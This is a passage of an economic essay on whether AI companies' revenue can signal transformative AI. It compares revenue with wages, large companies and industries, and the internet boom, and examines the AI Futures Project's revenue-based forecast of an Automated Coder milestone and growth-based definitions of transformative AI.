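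Workers can also compete on price. A bookkeeper who would otherwise lose the job might accept $35,000, which lowers the most that an AI company can charge. The wages used to calculate the threshold would then fall before AI did any of the work.

### A wage bill that moves

Labour's share of world GDP was already falling before AI had much effect. It went from 53.0 percent in 2015 to 52.6 percent in 2025, according to the UN Statistics Division. That drop of 0.4 percentage points in a $120 trillion world economy amounts to $480 billion a year, more than twice the size of the generative AI market. The International Labour Organization (ILO) found that output per hour rose by 58 percent between 2004 and 2024, while labour income rose by 53 percent. UN News' *Tech progress, automation, AI, cut workers’ share of wealth* (2024) reports that the ILO put the annual shortfall in workers' income at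 $2.4 trillion and warned that generative AI could push pay down further.

AI could also raise pay for some people. Fortune reports that Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Mechanize, expects wages to rise because people would be more valuable in "complementary roles that AI cannot perform". For example, if AI did all the drafting at an architecture firm, the firm might take on more projects and need more people to visit building sites. The total wage bill could then grow even as AI took over more of the work.

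A revenue threshold based on current wages changes as wages do. If competition from AI halved wages in remote jobs, the threshold would halve too, and AI revenue could cross it without growing. The simplest solution is to fix the wage bill at its level before widespread automation, as Erdil does with the $20 trillion figure. Labour's share of income would be a very slow indicator. Erdil noted that extending its trend in the United States would put the automation of remote work a century or more away.

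### New work and physical work

Some AI revenue comes from work that nobody was previously paid to do. A small shop that could not afford a designer might buy 200 AI-made product pictures for a few dollars, which replaces no one's pay. Huang made a similar point in Taipei in mid-2026. According to PC Gamer, he said that the world's 30 million software developers earn about $3 trillion a year and could produce work worth $9 trillion with AI, which he took as a reason to hire more of them. On his figures, AI would add $6 trillion of work without replacing anyone. If AI companies collected a tenth of that, they would earn $600 billion, three times the present market. Huang's figures are a sales argument and probably too high, but much of the revenue from coding agents may well come from programs that nobody would otherwise have written.

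Lower prices make this more likely. If AI did a task at a tenth of the wage and customers then bought ten times as much of it, AI companies would earn as much as people used to, and Erdil's threshold would work again for a different reason. The formula needs two more terms to cover such cases:

AI revenue = pay for the work × share of it that AI does × AI's price as a share of the wage × growth in the amount bought

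An estimate based on remote jobs leaves out physical work. If remote jobs pay $20 trillion, other jobs pay about $43 trillion, or two-thirds of the world's wages. AI could do all remote work while nurses, cooks, builders and drivers carried on much as before. Huang, quoted in Lichtenberg (2026), *Jensen Huang on why ‘agentic’ will rewire a $50 trillion economy*, described factories, warehouses, transport networks and cities as a $50 trillion opportunity that software had hardly touched, though that figure seems to measure the size of the industrial economy rather than its wages. Mechanize's $60 trillion includes physical work, but the company is starting with white-collar jobs because manual ones would need robots.

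If revenue from robots and self-driving cars counts as AI revenue, the total could reach the $20 trillion threshold while people still do much of the remote work. Excluding that revenue would avoid this problem, but then the threshold wouldn't reflect a transformation of physical work.

### Half of all remote work for $1 trillion

Suppose AI does half of all remote work, sells it at a tenth of the wage, and customers buy no more of it than before. AI companies then earn

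$20 trillion × 50% × 10% = $1 trillion a year

Employers used to pay $20 trillion for remote work and now pay $10 trillion to people and $1 trillion to AI companies. AI does half of the work, but AI companies receive only 9 percent of what employers now spend. The employers and their customers save $9 trillion, or 7.5 percent of world GDP. Unless they have found new jobs, the people who used to do the work that AI now does have lost $10 trillion in pay, about a sixth of the world's wage bill.

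That would be one of the largest economic changes in history, but the same $1 trillion could also come from much less automation at a higher price.

| Share of remote work that AI does | AI's price as a share of the wage | AI revenue per year |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | $20 trillion (Erdil) |
| 100% | 10% | $2 trillion (Greenblatt) |
| 50% | 50% | $5 trillion |
| 50% | 10% | $1 trillion |
| 15% | 33% | $1 trillion |
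| 5% | 100% | $1 trillion |
| 10% | 10% | $200 billion |
| 3% | 33% | $200 billion |
| 1% | 100% | $200 billion |

The last three rows all match today's revenue. If AI were already doing a tenth of the world's remote work at a tenth of the price, it would be producing work worth $2 trillion a year, most of it added in the past twelve months. US productivity growth over that period fits a multiplier of about 3 much better than one of 10, so the row with 3 percent of remote work is probably the most accurate. At that row's price, $1 trillion of revenue would mean AI did about 15 percent of remote work.

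AI companies' accounts can't show which row is right, because they record what customers paid but not what it would have cost to have people do the same work. Employers are better placed to know. If forecasters surveyed them about how many hours of paid work their AI systems had replaced, and what those hours used to cost, they could estimate the capture share instead of guessing it.

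## Parity with the largest companies and industries

Any threshold based on wages depends on a capture share, which nobody has measured. Forecasters can avoid estimating that share, or how much human work AI has replaced, by comparing AI revenue with the sales of an existing company or industry. Listed companies publish audited sales every year, and market researchers add them up by industry. The comparison also makes the scale easier to grasp, since most people have a better sense of Walmart's size than of $700 billion. In the online discussion of Larsen's argument, one participant considered it practically certain that large language models would become a bigger business than smartphones or internet advertising are today.

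### The distance still to go

Anthropic had annualised revenue of $81 billion at the end of October, making it the largest of the specialised AI developers. Walmart reported revenue of $713 billion for the year to January 2026 (Walmart, 2026). Amazon's 2025 sales were slightly higher, at $716.9 billion, according to Publishers Weekly's *Amazon Posts Record Results*. Alphabet, which owns Google, took in $109.9 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to PPC Land's *WPP Media sees AI as advertising's $1.3 trillion growth engine in 2026* (2026).

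| Company | Revenue per year | Multiple of Anthropic's $81 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $717 billion (2025) | 8.9 |
| Walmart | $713 billion (year to January 2026) | 8.8 |
| Nvidia | $463 billion (latest quarter × 4) | 5.7 |
| Alphabet | $440 billion (first quarter of 2026 × 4) | 5.4 |
| Toyota | about $330 billion | 4.1 |

These companies are growing too, so the time to catch one of them depends on both growth rates:

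years to parity = log(target's revenue ÷ AI revenue) ÷ log(AI growth factor ÷ target's growth factor)

Amazon (2026) reported second-quarter sales of $200.6 billion, up 20 percent from a year earlier, or about $800 billion annualised. If Amazon keeps growing at that rate and Anthropic triples its revenue every year, Anthropic will catch up in spring 2029. If Anthropic instead grows at its pace since July, it will catch up in early 2030. You and Bye's estimate of one to two years from August 2026 was for OpenAI and Anthropic combined. It seems about right for Alphabet, which the two companies would pass in early 2028, but slightly too early for Amazon, which they would pass in autumn 2028.

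The industry comparison uses the whole generative AI market of $200 billion. Popal, Reith and Scarsella (2025), analysts at the research firm IDC, forecast that smartphone sales would reach a record $578.9 billion in 2026. That may be a little high, since Counterpoint Research's *Global OEM Shipment by Revenue and ASP, Q4 2025* (2026) puts the best quarter ever at $142 billion, and four such quarters would total $568 billion.

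WPP Media's *This Year Next Year 2026 Midyear Forecast* (2026) projects $1.3 trillion of advertising worldwide in 2026. The company's earlier *2025 Global End-of-Year Forecast* (2025) projected that 83.7 percent of 2026 advertising would be digital, which is about $1.1 trillion of the newer total. US digital advertising came to $294.6 billion in 2025, according to PPC Land's *US digital ad revenue hits $294.6B in 2025* (2026).

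The other figures are rougher. The technology analyst Evans (2026) calls mobile networks a trillion-dollar industry. The oil figure in the table was calculated by assuming that the world buys 100 million barrels a day at $80 each.

| Industry | Revenue per year | Multiple of the $200 billion base | Date AI would pass it if revenue tripled every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television advertising | under $178 billion (2025) | passed | already passed |
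| US digital advertising | $295 billion (2025) | 1.5 | April 2027 |
| Smartphones | $579 billion (2026 forecast) | 2.9 | November 2027 |
| Mobile networks | about $1 trillion | 5 | May 2028 |
| Digital advertising | about $1.1 trillion (2026 forecast) | 5.4 | June 2028 |
| All advertising | $1.3 trillion (2026 forecast) | 6.5 | August 2028 |
| Crude oil | about $2.9 trillion | 15 | May 2029 |

(The dates assume that the other industries stand still. The advertising totals overlap.)

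AI has already passed only one of these industries, television. PPC Land reports that advertising on shopping sites overtook television in 2025, with $178.2 billion. The prediction about smartphones also looks fairly safe, since AI revenue would only have to triple once more. Overtaking internet advertising would take another seven months of growth at that rate, and advertising as a whole is growing by 8.9 percent this year.

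These comparisons depend on what counts as AI revenue. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* compares four widely cited figures for 2025 that differ by up to a factor of 40. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures counted $37 billion of spending on generative AI by American companies, while Gartner counted $1.478 trillion of AI spending of all kinds worldwide. By Gartner's count, AI was already larger than the whole advertising industry in 2025. A forecast that AI will overtake an industry therefore means little unless the forecaster says which count to use.

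AI spending also makes some of the targets bigger. Nvidia sells most of its chips for use in AI. Amazon's cloud division, which rents computers to AI developers among others, grew by 37 percent in the year to the second quarter, its fastest in 18 quarters. WPP Media credits AI investment with much of the growth in advertising, partly because AI companies are buying advertisements. Catching up with these businesses is harder than catching up with oil or television, and success would be a little ambiguous because some of the same spending would count on both sides of the comparison.

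### The Walmart objection

One critic of Larsen's argument thought the lower end of the range, $100 billion a year, was far too low, because Walmart sells about $700 billion a year and Toyota about $330 billion, and neither is close to AGI. The critic wanted a threshold of at least $1 trillion for this kind of argument, and preferably closer to $10 trillion.

The objection applies equally to a threshold for economic transformation. Toyota and Walmart became very large while the economies around them grew at ordinary rates. Amazon is a better example because it is a technology company that has already reached parity. It started in 1994 as an online bookshop and now sells slightly more in a year than Walmart, yet US productivity growth over the past year was close to its long-run average.

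Another participant replied that Walmart was a poor comparison because a retailer's revenue mostly comes from spending that would have happened anyway, while AI companies sell something that nobody could buy before. If Walmart's sales doubled next year, the participant argued, shoppers would have switched from other stores, since people wouldn't buy twice as much food.

Walmart spent $535 billion of its $713 billion in revenue on the goods it sold, according to Walmart's *Segments and Disaggregated Revenue*. Its online business shows how sales through a new technology can grow quickly while a company's total sales grow slowly. Walmart's US online sales rose 26 percent in a year, from $79.3 billion to $99.6 billion, according to Retail Insight Network's *Walmart FY26 revenue rises 4.7%* (2026). Its total US sales rose only 4.4 percent, to $483 billion, according to Retail Insight Network's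 *Walmart FY26 revenue up 4.7%*. Both increases were about $20 billion, so sales in stores hardly changed. The simplest explanation is that customers ordered online what they used to buy in stores, though store sales might have been flat anyway.

Advertising suggests that relabelling can happen on a much larger scale. Digital advertising, which Google and Meta sell, didn't exist in 1990 and is now worth over $1 trillion a year. But total advertising grew at about the same rate as GDP for decades, according to Axios' *Ad market reaches its highest share of GDP* (2026), and has only now passed the share of GDP it reached in 2000. Most of the digital money therefore seems to have come from newspaper and television advertising budgets. Some of the growth since the pandemic has been new spending, partly because millions of small businesses can now afford to advertise.

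Some of what people call AI revenue is existing revenue under a new label. eMarketer expects $32 billion of "AI advertising" in the United States in 2026, but PPC Land notes that more than 80 percent of it will be ads placed next to AI-written material, such as ordinary search ads beside Google's AI summaries. Chatbots like ChatGPT are expected to bring in less than $1 billion of it. Adding the full $32 billion to the AI market would mostly relabel Google's existing business. *Exploring real revenue in AI* (Post, 2026) lists three large opportunities for AI companies, and in two of them, cloud computing and digital advertising, AI could take over existing spending as well as add to it.

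Subscriptions and coding agents look more like new products, but customers may still pay for them by cutting other spending. A company that spends $1 million on AI and cancels a $1 million contract with an outside software firm has moved its spending, much as Walmart's shoppers did. If it keeps the contract and writes twice as much software, it has increased its output, but the AI developer's revenue is $1 million in both cases.

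Some customers may not know yet which of these they are doing. In *Exponential View Has an Informed View of the Money Flows*, the economist DeLong wonders whether they find AI useful now or are paying to be ready for later systems that will be useful, and he thinks nobody knows. He quotes Exponential View's example of Uber, which spends about $1,500 on AI per engineer. That is small compared with an engineer's salary, so it could easily be an experiment.

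Even if all AI revenue paid for something new, that would not justify a threshold of $100 billion, or even $700 billion. Modern smartphones did not exist before 2007, and although they replaced some cameras and music players, few people would call them a relabelled product. Smartphone sales now total $579 billion a year, about half a percent of world GDP, yet the world economy has not grown unusually fast since they appeared. If AI revenue does pay for something new, that is still a good reason to take a dollar of it more seriously than a dollar of grocery sales.

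### The internet as a precedent

Someone else in the discussion asked whether Larsen's logic would have worked for earlier economic shifts, such as industrial farming or the internet. The internet is easier to check because its revenue also started near zero and grew extremely fast.

In the essay for Epoch AI, Erdil used this history to argue that AI revenue growth would slow. By his figures, internet companies worldwide earned less than $1 billion in 1990 and $800 billion in 2000, so their revenue doubled every year on average. After the dotcom crash, growth slowed by a factor of ten. Erdil puts today's revenue below $10 trillion and thinks it has doubled at most twice since 2000 after inflation. US prices have nearly doubled since then, so two doublings after inflation would bring revenue to about $6 trillion, or 5 percent of world GDP.

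The $800 billion in internet revenue must include a lot of equipment and other goods, because Amazon's sales in 2000 were under $3 billion. It is still a rough guide to the size of the boom. It equalled about 2.4 percent of world GDP, which was then about $34 trillion. To be as large relative to today's economy, AI would need revenue of about $2.8 trillion a year, which is 14 times the current market. If revenue tripled every year, it would reach that level in spring 2029.

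Official US statistics give a rough picture of what happened to the economy in the meantime.

| Period | Internet revenue | US GDP growth per year | US growth in output per hour, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979–1990 | close to zero | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 1990–2000 | doubled every year | 3.4% | 2.2% |
| 2000–2007 | grew far more slowly | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| 2007–2019 | kept growing | 1.8% | 1.5% |

Output per hour grew faster from 1990 to 2007 than in the 1980s, and by 2007 it was about 16 percent higher than it would have been at the 1980s rate. Economists generally attribute much of this gain to information technology, though that includes computers and software that had little to do with the internet. A 16 percent gain is large for a country, but it took 17 years to build up, and GDP growth in the 1990s was less than half a percentage point higher than in the 1980s.

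Productivity growth went back to 1.5 percent after 2007, even though internet companies kept growing and far more people were using them. Growth might have been lower without the internet, and no statistic can rule that out. Still, the internet became a multi-trillion-dollar industry without bringing the lasting acceleration in growth that someone might have predicted in 1990.

Productivity grew fastest in 2000–2007, after the revenue boom had ended, so revenue growth in a given year was a bad guide to productivity growth in that year. This is a problem for forecasters who use revenue as an early sign, though it gives some support to people who think the effects of AI will arrive late.

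A forecaster in 2000 could have done You and Bye's naive calculation for the internet. Revenue of $800 billion, doubling every year, would have matched the world economy of the time in about five and a half years, slightly less than the six years they calculate for AI. After ten years of steady growth, the internet trend looked at least as solid as the AI trend does today.

AI may do better, for two reasons. Business Engineer, summarising Exponential View's research, reports that generative AI revenue is growing three times as fast as revenue did in any earlier wave of information technology, including the internet and cloud computing. AI can also do some work itself, whereas the internet mostly helped people find things, buy things and talk to each other, so AI's market could be much larger than the internet's. This second argument depends on what AI will be able to do, however, not on whether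 its revenue has come near that of any existing industry.

### What parity adds to growth

Suppose AI revenue triples every year and catches up with digital advertising in June 2028. It would then have grown by about $890 billion in a year and a half. If all of this were new output and replaced nothing, it would add about half a percentage point a year to world growth, which is normally around 3 percent. If AI took ten years to get there, it would add less than a tenth of a point a year. In both cases AI would be as large a business as digital advertising, but its revenue alone would not lift world growth far outside the usual range.

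If each dollar of revenue added $3 to GDP, the faster climb would add about 1.4 percentage points to annual GDP growth. At Greenblatt's $10, it would add nearly 5 points, which would be unprecedented in the modern record. Choosing between these estimates requires an estimate of the capture share, which the comparison with other industries was supposed to make unnecessary.

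## A revenue level tied to the automation of programming

The AI Futures Project doesn't need a capture share, because it uses revenue to estimate what AI can do, regardless of AI's share of the economy. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August 2026, Eli Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead added AI revenue to the group's forecasting model to estimate when AI will reach the group's Automated Coder milestone.

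### What counts as an Automated Coder

A company has reached the Automated Coder milestone when it would sooner fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It does not have to actually fire anyone. Suppose AI wrote 95 percent of a company's code, but every project would stall within a week without engineers to plan it and fix the mistakes. The company would probably keep the engineers and give up the AI, so it would not have an Automated Coder yet. The definition covers only programming, so a company could meet it and still need people to choose which experiments to run.

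The model originally dated the milestone by time horizon, METR's measure of the length of programming task that AI can complete, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Its developers now think this method has huge weaknesses. It is unclear what task length corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite length does, and people disagree strongly about how sharply the trend will bend upward. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) pointed out that a single parameter for the bend could move the milestone from 2028 to 2049.

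So the paper adds two methods. One extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies, and the other extrapolates revenue.

### From revenue to a date

The revenue method relies on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale that merges many benchmarks into one score. In August the authors put the current level at 161 and assumed that it was rising by 15 points a year. They then fitted an exponential curve to the annualised revenue of the leading AI developer, leaving out chip makers like Nvidia:

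revenue = revenue today × 10^((ECI − ECI today) ÷ points per tenfold rise)

So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in ECI score. Each author guesses how much revenue the leading developer will have when it first has an Automated Coder. The curve relating revenue to ECI converts that guess into a score, and the rest of the model estimates when AI will reach that score.

For example, Anthropic had annualised revenue of $65 billion at the end of July. Suppose that its revenue grows sixfold a year and that the milestone corresponds to $600 billion. (The $600 billion is an assumption for this example, chosen because it leads to roughly the date that Kokotajlo forecasts.) With logarithms to base 10:

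points per tenfold rise = 15 ÷ log 6 ≈ 19.3

points still needed = 19.3 × log(600 ÷ 65) ≈ 18.6

ECI at the milestone = 161 + 18.6 ≈ 180

time needed = 18.6 ÷ 15 ≈ 1.24 years, or late October 2027

Extending the revenue trend directly gives the same date as going through ECI, unless the pace of progress changes. If companies built data centres more slowly and ECI rose by only 10 points a year, those 18.6 points would take until June 2028. If AI helped researchers improve AI faster, the date would come sooner.

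The revenue level is the least certain input, but an error in it changes the projected date less than one might expect. The table shows when the leading developer would reach several levels. The first two columns of dates start from $65 billion in July. The last column starts from Anthropic's $81 billion at the end of October and assumes that revenue keeps growing at its rate since July, a factor of about 2.4 a year.

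| Revenue at the milestone | Sevenfold growth | Fivefold growth | Autumn pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | May 2027 | July 2027 | April 2028 |
| $600 billion | September 2027 | December 2027 | February 2029 |
| $1 trillion | December 2027 | April 2028 | September 2029 |
| $3 trillion | July 2028 | December 2028 | December 2030 |

At the assumed growth rates, a tenfold error in the guess moves the date by 14 to 17 months, far less than the 21 years in METR's example. At the autumn pace, however, the same error moves it by 32 months.

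### Why the authors assume slower growth than Anthropic's

Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for several years, but the authors expected growth to slow soon and used a median of five- to sevenfold a year for current growth. They acknowledge that the fitted curve leaves out causes of revenue growth other than better AI, such as the share of computing power a company uses to serve customers and its margin on each sale. A company can raise both for a while, but not indefinitely. Even with both held constant, revenue might not rise exponentially with ECI.

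Another good reason for a lower number is that part of Anthropic's growth was a change in who led the market. You and Bye note that Anthropic was coming from behind and overtaking OpenAI. The leading developer's revenue grew from about $5.5 billion at the start of 2025, when OpenAI led, to $65 billion at the end of July 2026, when Anthropic did. That is about a twelvefold rise in 19 months, or a factor of 4.8 a year. If ECI rose by 15 points a year throughout, a tenfold rise in revenue corresponded to about 22 ECI points. The figure of 15 points seems to describe Anthropic better than whichever company was ahead.

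Fivefold growth was therefore a reasonable assumption in August, and sevenfold was probably too high. Growth since then has been well below both.

### Do the three methods really agree?

The authors were surprised that time horizon, coding uplift and revenue all gave similar dates for the milestone. Kokotajlo said he had guessed the inputs without working out the results in his head, and he became somewhat more confident when the answers matched.

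Coding uplift is the authors' favourite method. The simple version uses Kokotajlo's median estimate that AI makes engineers twice as fast today, an uplift of 2, and that the gain above 1 doubles every five months. He takes an uplift of 20 to correspond to an Automated Coder. Growing the gain from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. In the full model, progress can speed up as AI takes over more of the work. Kokotajlo's version of it gives a median of October 2027, according to figures that a reader quoted from the model's website in a comment to the AI Futures Project.

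All three authors give uplift the most weight. It has 49.9 percent of the weight in Kokotajlo's forecast, according to the same reader's figures, and revenue and time horizon together have about half. The authors prefer uplift partly because they have a better idea of how much uplift would correspond to an Automated Coder.

Its weakness is that nobody knows the present level. A METR study found that AI made programmers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, but METR thought this was an underestimate because AI enthusiasts were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average speedup of 4 times in an internal survey, which the authors thought was probably too high. Revenue has the opposite problem. Today's figure is fairly well known, but the level at the milestone is a guess, which is a decent reason to use both measures.

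The agreement is still weaker evidence than agreement between three separate studies would be. The same people guessed the inputs for all three methods, and they admit that they may have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views. They tried to choose the inputs without looking at the results first, but Lifland had already seen the output of the simple uplift model when he chose his uplift inputs. All three methods also depend on the same model of how quickly AI capability will grow, so an error in that model would move all the dates in the same direction.

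The authors' overall forecasts, which include their own adjustments to the model, are much further apart than the methods.

| Author | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

(The forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowdown.)

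Lifland moved his dates later because the model might contain mistakes and a shortage of good training data might slow progress. He had made a similar adjustment to the group's previous model, and he thinks the later date now looks more accurate. Three people who shared a model and most of their evidence had medians more than two years apart, which indicates the uncertainty better than one author's three matching dates.

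### What readers objected to

Several readers doubted that revenue was a good guide to capability. One pointed out that if enough companies had models close to the best, competition could hold down revenue while capability kept rising. Suppose three companies built an Automated Coder within a few months of each other and cut their prices to win customers. The leader might then be earning $200 billion, and a forecaster waiting for $600 billion would miss the milestone.

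Others worried about the reverse, that a company could sell more AI without getting much closer to AI that works without human coders. One reader argued that much of 2026's revenue came from trial projects at large companies and from computing deals financed by the suppliers themselves, so revenue could keep growing even if capabilities didn't improve. The reader gave no figures for either source. The part about adoption is plausible, however, since You and Bye also expect AI revenue to keep growing for some time even if the models stop improving.

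These errors push the forecast in opposite directions. If new customers raise revenue faster than capability rises, the fitted curve is too steep and the predicted date is too early. If competition holds prices down, the curve is too flat and the predicted date is too late. The two errors could cancel out, but there is no reason to expect them to.

A reader also questioned the step from speeding up programmers to replacing them, because however much AI multiplies an engineer's output, it produces nothing with zero engineers unless it can work alone. Another participant replied that AI was already gradually taking over more of the work, so uplift should still indicate how close it is to doing everything. The reply seems reasonable for uplift but less so for revenue. A coding agent that made every engineer 20 times as productive but still needed an engineer to supervise it could be hugely profitable,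 and customers might pay nearly as much for it as for an Automated Coder.

Even with better financial data, revenue could still lag behind the automation of programming, because an AI company can use a new model itself before selling it, especially if computing power is scarce. Its first Automated Coder might spend months writing the company's own code while customers paid for an older system.

### Faster progress and slower sales

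Since August, the evidence on capability and the evidence on revenue have diverged. METR studied Anthropic for 11 weeks, with access to internal data and interviews with staff. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports METR's estimate that since October 2025 the score of Anthropic's models on an internal version of the index had been rising by about 29 points a year, up from about 15. METR's central estimate was that progress had become 1.9 times as fast, but its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how hard it assumed the test questions were.

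If the index rises 29 points a year, the worked example would put the milestone in March 2027, but revenue would have to grow 32-fold a year. Anthropic's revenue has grown at a rate of about 2.4-fold a year since July. Its growth earlier in 2026 was much faster but still didn't fit the old curve. Revenue rose ninefold in the first ten months of the year, while at METR's rate the index rose by about 24 points. A tenfold rise in revenue therefore corresponded to a rise of about 25 points in the index.

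Some of this gap may close, because METR looked at models inside the company and customers may not have been able to buy the best ones yet. For now, anyone using the revenue method has to choose between extending the autumn's sales, which puts a $600 billion milestone in early 2029, and following the faster rise in capability, which points to 2027.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) base their forecast on AI capability. They all expect that a Superhuman AI Researcher will likely arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. This is a more demanding milestone, at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. METR's report influenced them more than any other source. They list five simple models in support of the forecast, none of which extrapolates revenue.

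Under the new forecast, the revenue level could also be far below $600 billion. If Anthropic stays in the lead and keeps growing at its autumn pace, its annualised revenue will be about $225 billion at the end of 2027. If an Automated Coder arrived before then, the revenue level would be even lower.

The same update gives some reason to doubt the agreement in August. It estimates that METR's findings imply AI is already making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the most aggressive of the three, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4 percent.

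### A cause of transformation or its effect

The $600 billion threshold for the Automated Coder is half a percent of world GDP and 3% of Erdil's $20 trillion for remote work. Both figures could be right, because they mark different events. Erdil's is the amount AI companies might collect once AI has replaced a large class of workers, while the Automated Coder threshold is meant to mark a possible cause of such changes. Kokotajlo can therefore expect the milestone at well under $1 trillion in AI revenue and still extrapolate that revenue to most of the world economy in the early 2030s.

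The cause can be small because the first workers affected are the engineers at one company. If AI could do all of their programming, the company could test more ideas and might build better AI sooner. That AI could take over more of the research, and its successors might eventually outperform top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a level called Top-Expert-Dominating AI. Only then could most of the world's office work be automated. When AI first automates the company's programming, national statistics would show almost no effect, and the company's revenue need not be unusually high.

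The time the later steps will take is at least as uncertain as the date of the first step. In August, Kokotajlo's median for Top-Expert-Dominating AI was November 2028, one year after his median for an Automated Coder. Halstead allowed for much longer gaps. To account for AI speeding up chip production, he capped the gap at two, five or ten years in about three-quarters of his simulations and set no limit in the rest.

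A forecaster could accept the $600 billion threshold and still expect little economic change for decades. Erdil, for example, doubts that AI could greatly speed up AI research without much more computing power. If he is right, an Automated Coder would be a valuable product but would speed up AI research only somewhat, and slower steps would limit the pace of economic change. Kokotajlo's view implies that the most important developments will happen before AI revenue reaches $20 trillion, so people who wait for that threshold will get their warning after those developments.

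The two kinds of threshold also need different checks. Economists can check a claim about economic effects against data on GDP, wages and employment. To check a claim that a company has an Automated Coder, someone has to find out how well its projects would go without the engineers. METR came closer to this at Anthropic than anyone could from the company's accounts. Outside researchers rarely get that much access, so revenue may still be a useful clue at other companies.

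## How much revenue faster economic growth would require

The best-known definitions of transformative AI describe its effect on the economy, usually as a rate of growth, and don't mention revenue or programming. A forecaster applying them therefore has to work out how large the AI industry must become before it can speed up growth that much.

### The definitions

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. He wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. The comparison leaves a lot to judgement, and his colleague Muehlhauser later reported in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that most people who came across it misunderstood it.

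Karnofsky also gave a more detailed definition, under which AI is transformative if it meets any of three conditions. The first is that it can do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that then drives such a transition. The second is that it is a surveillance system, a weapon or another AI-centred technology that drives the transition itself. The third is that it can do, without human help and at a similar cost to human workers, the tasks that accounted for most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of world wages in 2016.

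The description based on wages comes closest to a revenue level. Half of today's wage bill is about $31 trillion, and AI companies would earn that much if their systems did all the work those wages pay for at the same price. But Karnofsky required only that AI be capable of the work, so AI could meet his description before anyone had paid for it.

Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI as software that would speed up world economic growth tenfold, as the industrial revolution did. World output grew by about 0.1 percent a year before 1700 and about 1 percent a year after 1850. Another tenfold increase, from today's 2–3 percent, would mean growth of 20–30 percent a year, and the world economy would double in about four years or less. The definition, quoted in *How does David Roodman’s world GDP model translate to TAI timelines?*, assumes that people use the software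 everywhere it would be profitable. AI that could double the economy in four years would therefore count even if governments kept most of it off the market, and its revenue would then be a poor guide to whether it was transformative.

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, used "explosive growth" to mean growth of more than 30 percent a year. Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), also required world output to exceed 130 percent of its highest level in any earlier year. If a war halved world output and it then grew by 40 percent, the recovery would not count because output would still be only 70 percent of its peak.

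*A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) uses a milder definition. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), it defines transformative AI as AI that raises total factor productivity growth to at least three to five times its historical average. Total factor productivity rises when an economy produces more from the same amount of labour and capital (White House, *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence*). In the United States it has grown by roughly 1 percent a year over the long run, so the threshold there is about 3–5 percent a year.

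### Converting growth into revenue

Hulten's theorem, named after the economist Charles Hulten, provides a way to do the conversion. When an industry becomes more productive, the productivity of the whole economy rises by that gain multiplied by the industry's Domar weight, which is its sales divided by GDP:

added productivity growth = industry's productivity growth × (industry's sales ÷ GDP)

The weight is based on total sales because a more efficient firm saves on everything it buys. A bakery that learns to make the same bread with 10 percent less of every input saves on flour as well as wages.

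Applying the theorem requires a figure for productivity growth at AI companies, which we can estimate from the price of AI. If a company needs only half as many resources to answer the same question, competition should eventually halve the price. *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats the fall in AI's price relative to other prices as a sign of how much faster productivity is rising among AI's producers than among its users.

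Suppose that the price of AI of a given quality halves every year. In logarithms, which economists use because yearly gains compound, a halving is a change of 0.69. AI's Domar weight is about 0.17 percent, so

addition to world growth = 0.17% × 0.69 ≈ 0.12 percentage points a year

For the United States, half of the $200 billion base is about 0.3 percent of GDP, which would add about 0.2 percentage points to growth. Output per hour grew about 0.2 points faster over the past year than its average since 1947. The match is probably luck, since productivity growth varies by far more than that from year to year, but an effect this small is consistent with the data.

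Running the calculation backwards gives the revenue that a given acceleration requires:

AI revenue ÷ GDP = (ln of new growth factor − ln of old growth factor) ÷ log fall in AI's price

Raising world growth from 3 to 6 percent would require AI revenue of (0.058 − 0.030) ÷ 0.69, or about 4 percent of GDP, which is about $5 trillion a year. Raising it from 3 to 30 percent would require (0.262 − 0.030) ÷ 0.69, or about a third of GDP.

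| Definition | Acceleration | AI revenue as a share of world GDP | AI revenue per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, lower end | productivity growth from 1% to 3% | 2.8% | $3.4 trillion |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, upper end | productivity growth from 1% to 5% | 5.6% | $6.7 trillion |
| Cotra, economy doubles in four years | GDP growth from 3% to 19% | 21% | $25 trillion |
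| Davidson | GDP growth from 3% to 30% | 34% | $40 trillion |

These amounts depend heavily on how quickly AI gets cheaper. Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimate in *Measuring the AI Economy* that AI's quality-adjusted price falls by about 94 percent a year. They note that even in fast-moving industries such as chips, falls of 20–30 percent a year are outliers.

| Yearly fall in AI's price | Addition to world growth at today's revenue | Revenue for 3 extra points of growth | Revenue for 30 percent growth |
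|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.04 points | $15 trillion | $125 trillion |
| 50% | 0.12 points | $5.0 trillion | $40 trillion |
| 75% | 0.23 points | $2.5 trillion | $20 trillion |
| 94% | 0.47 points | $1.2 trillion | $10 trillion |

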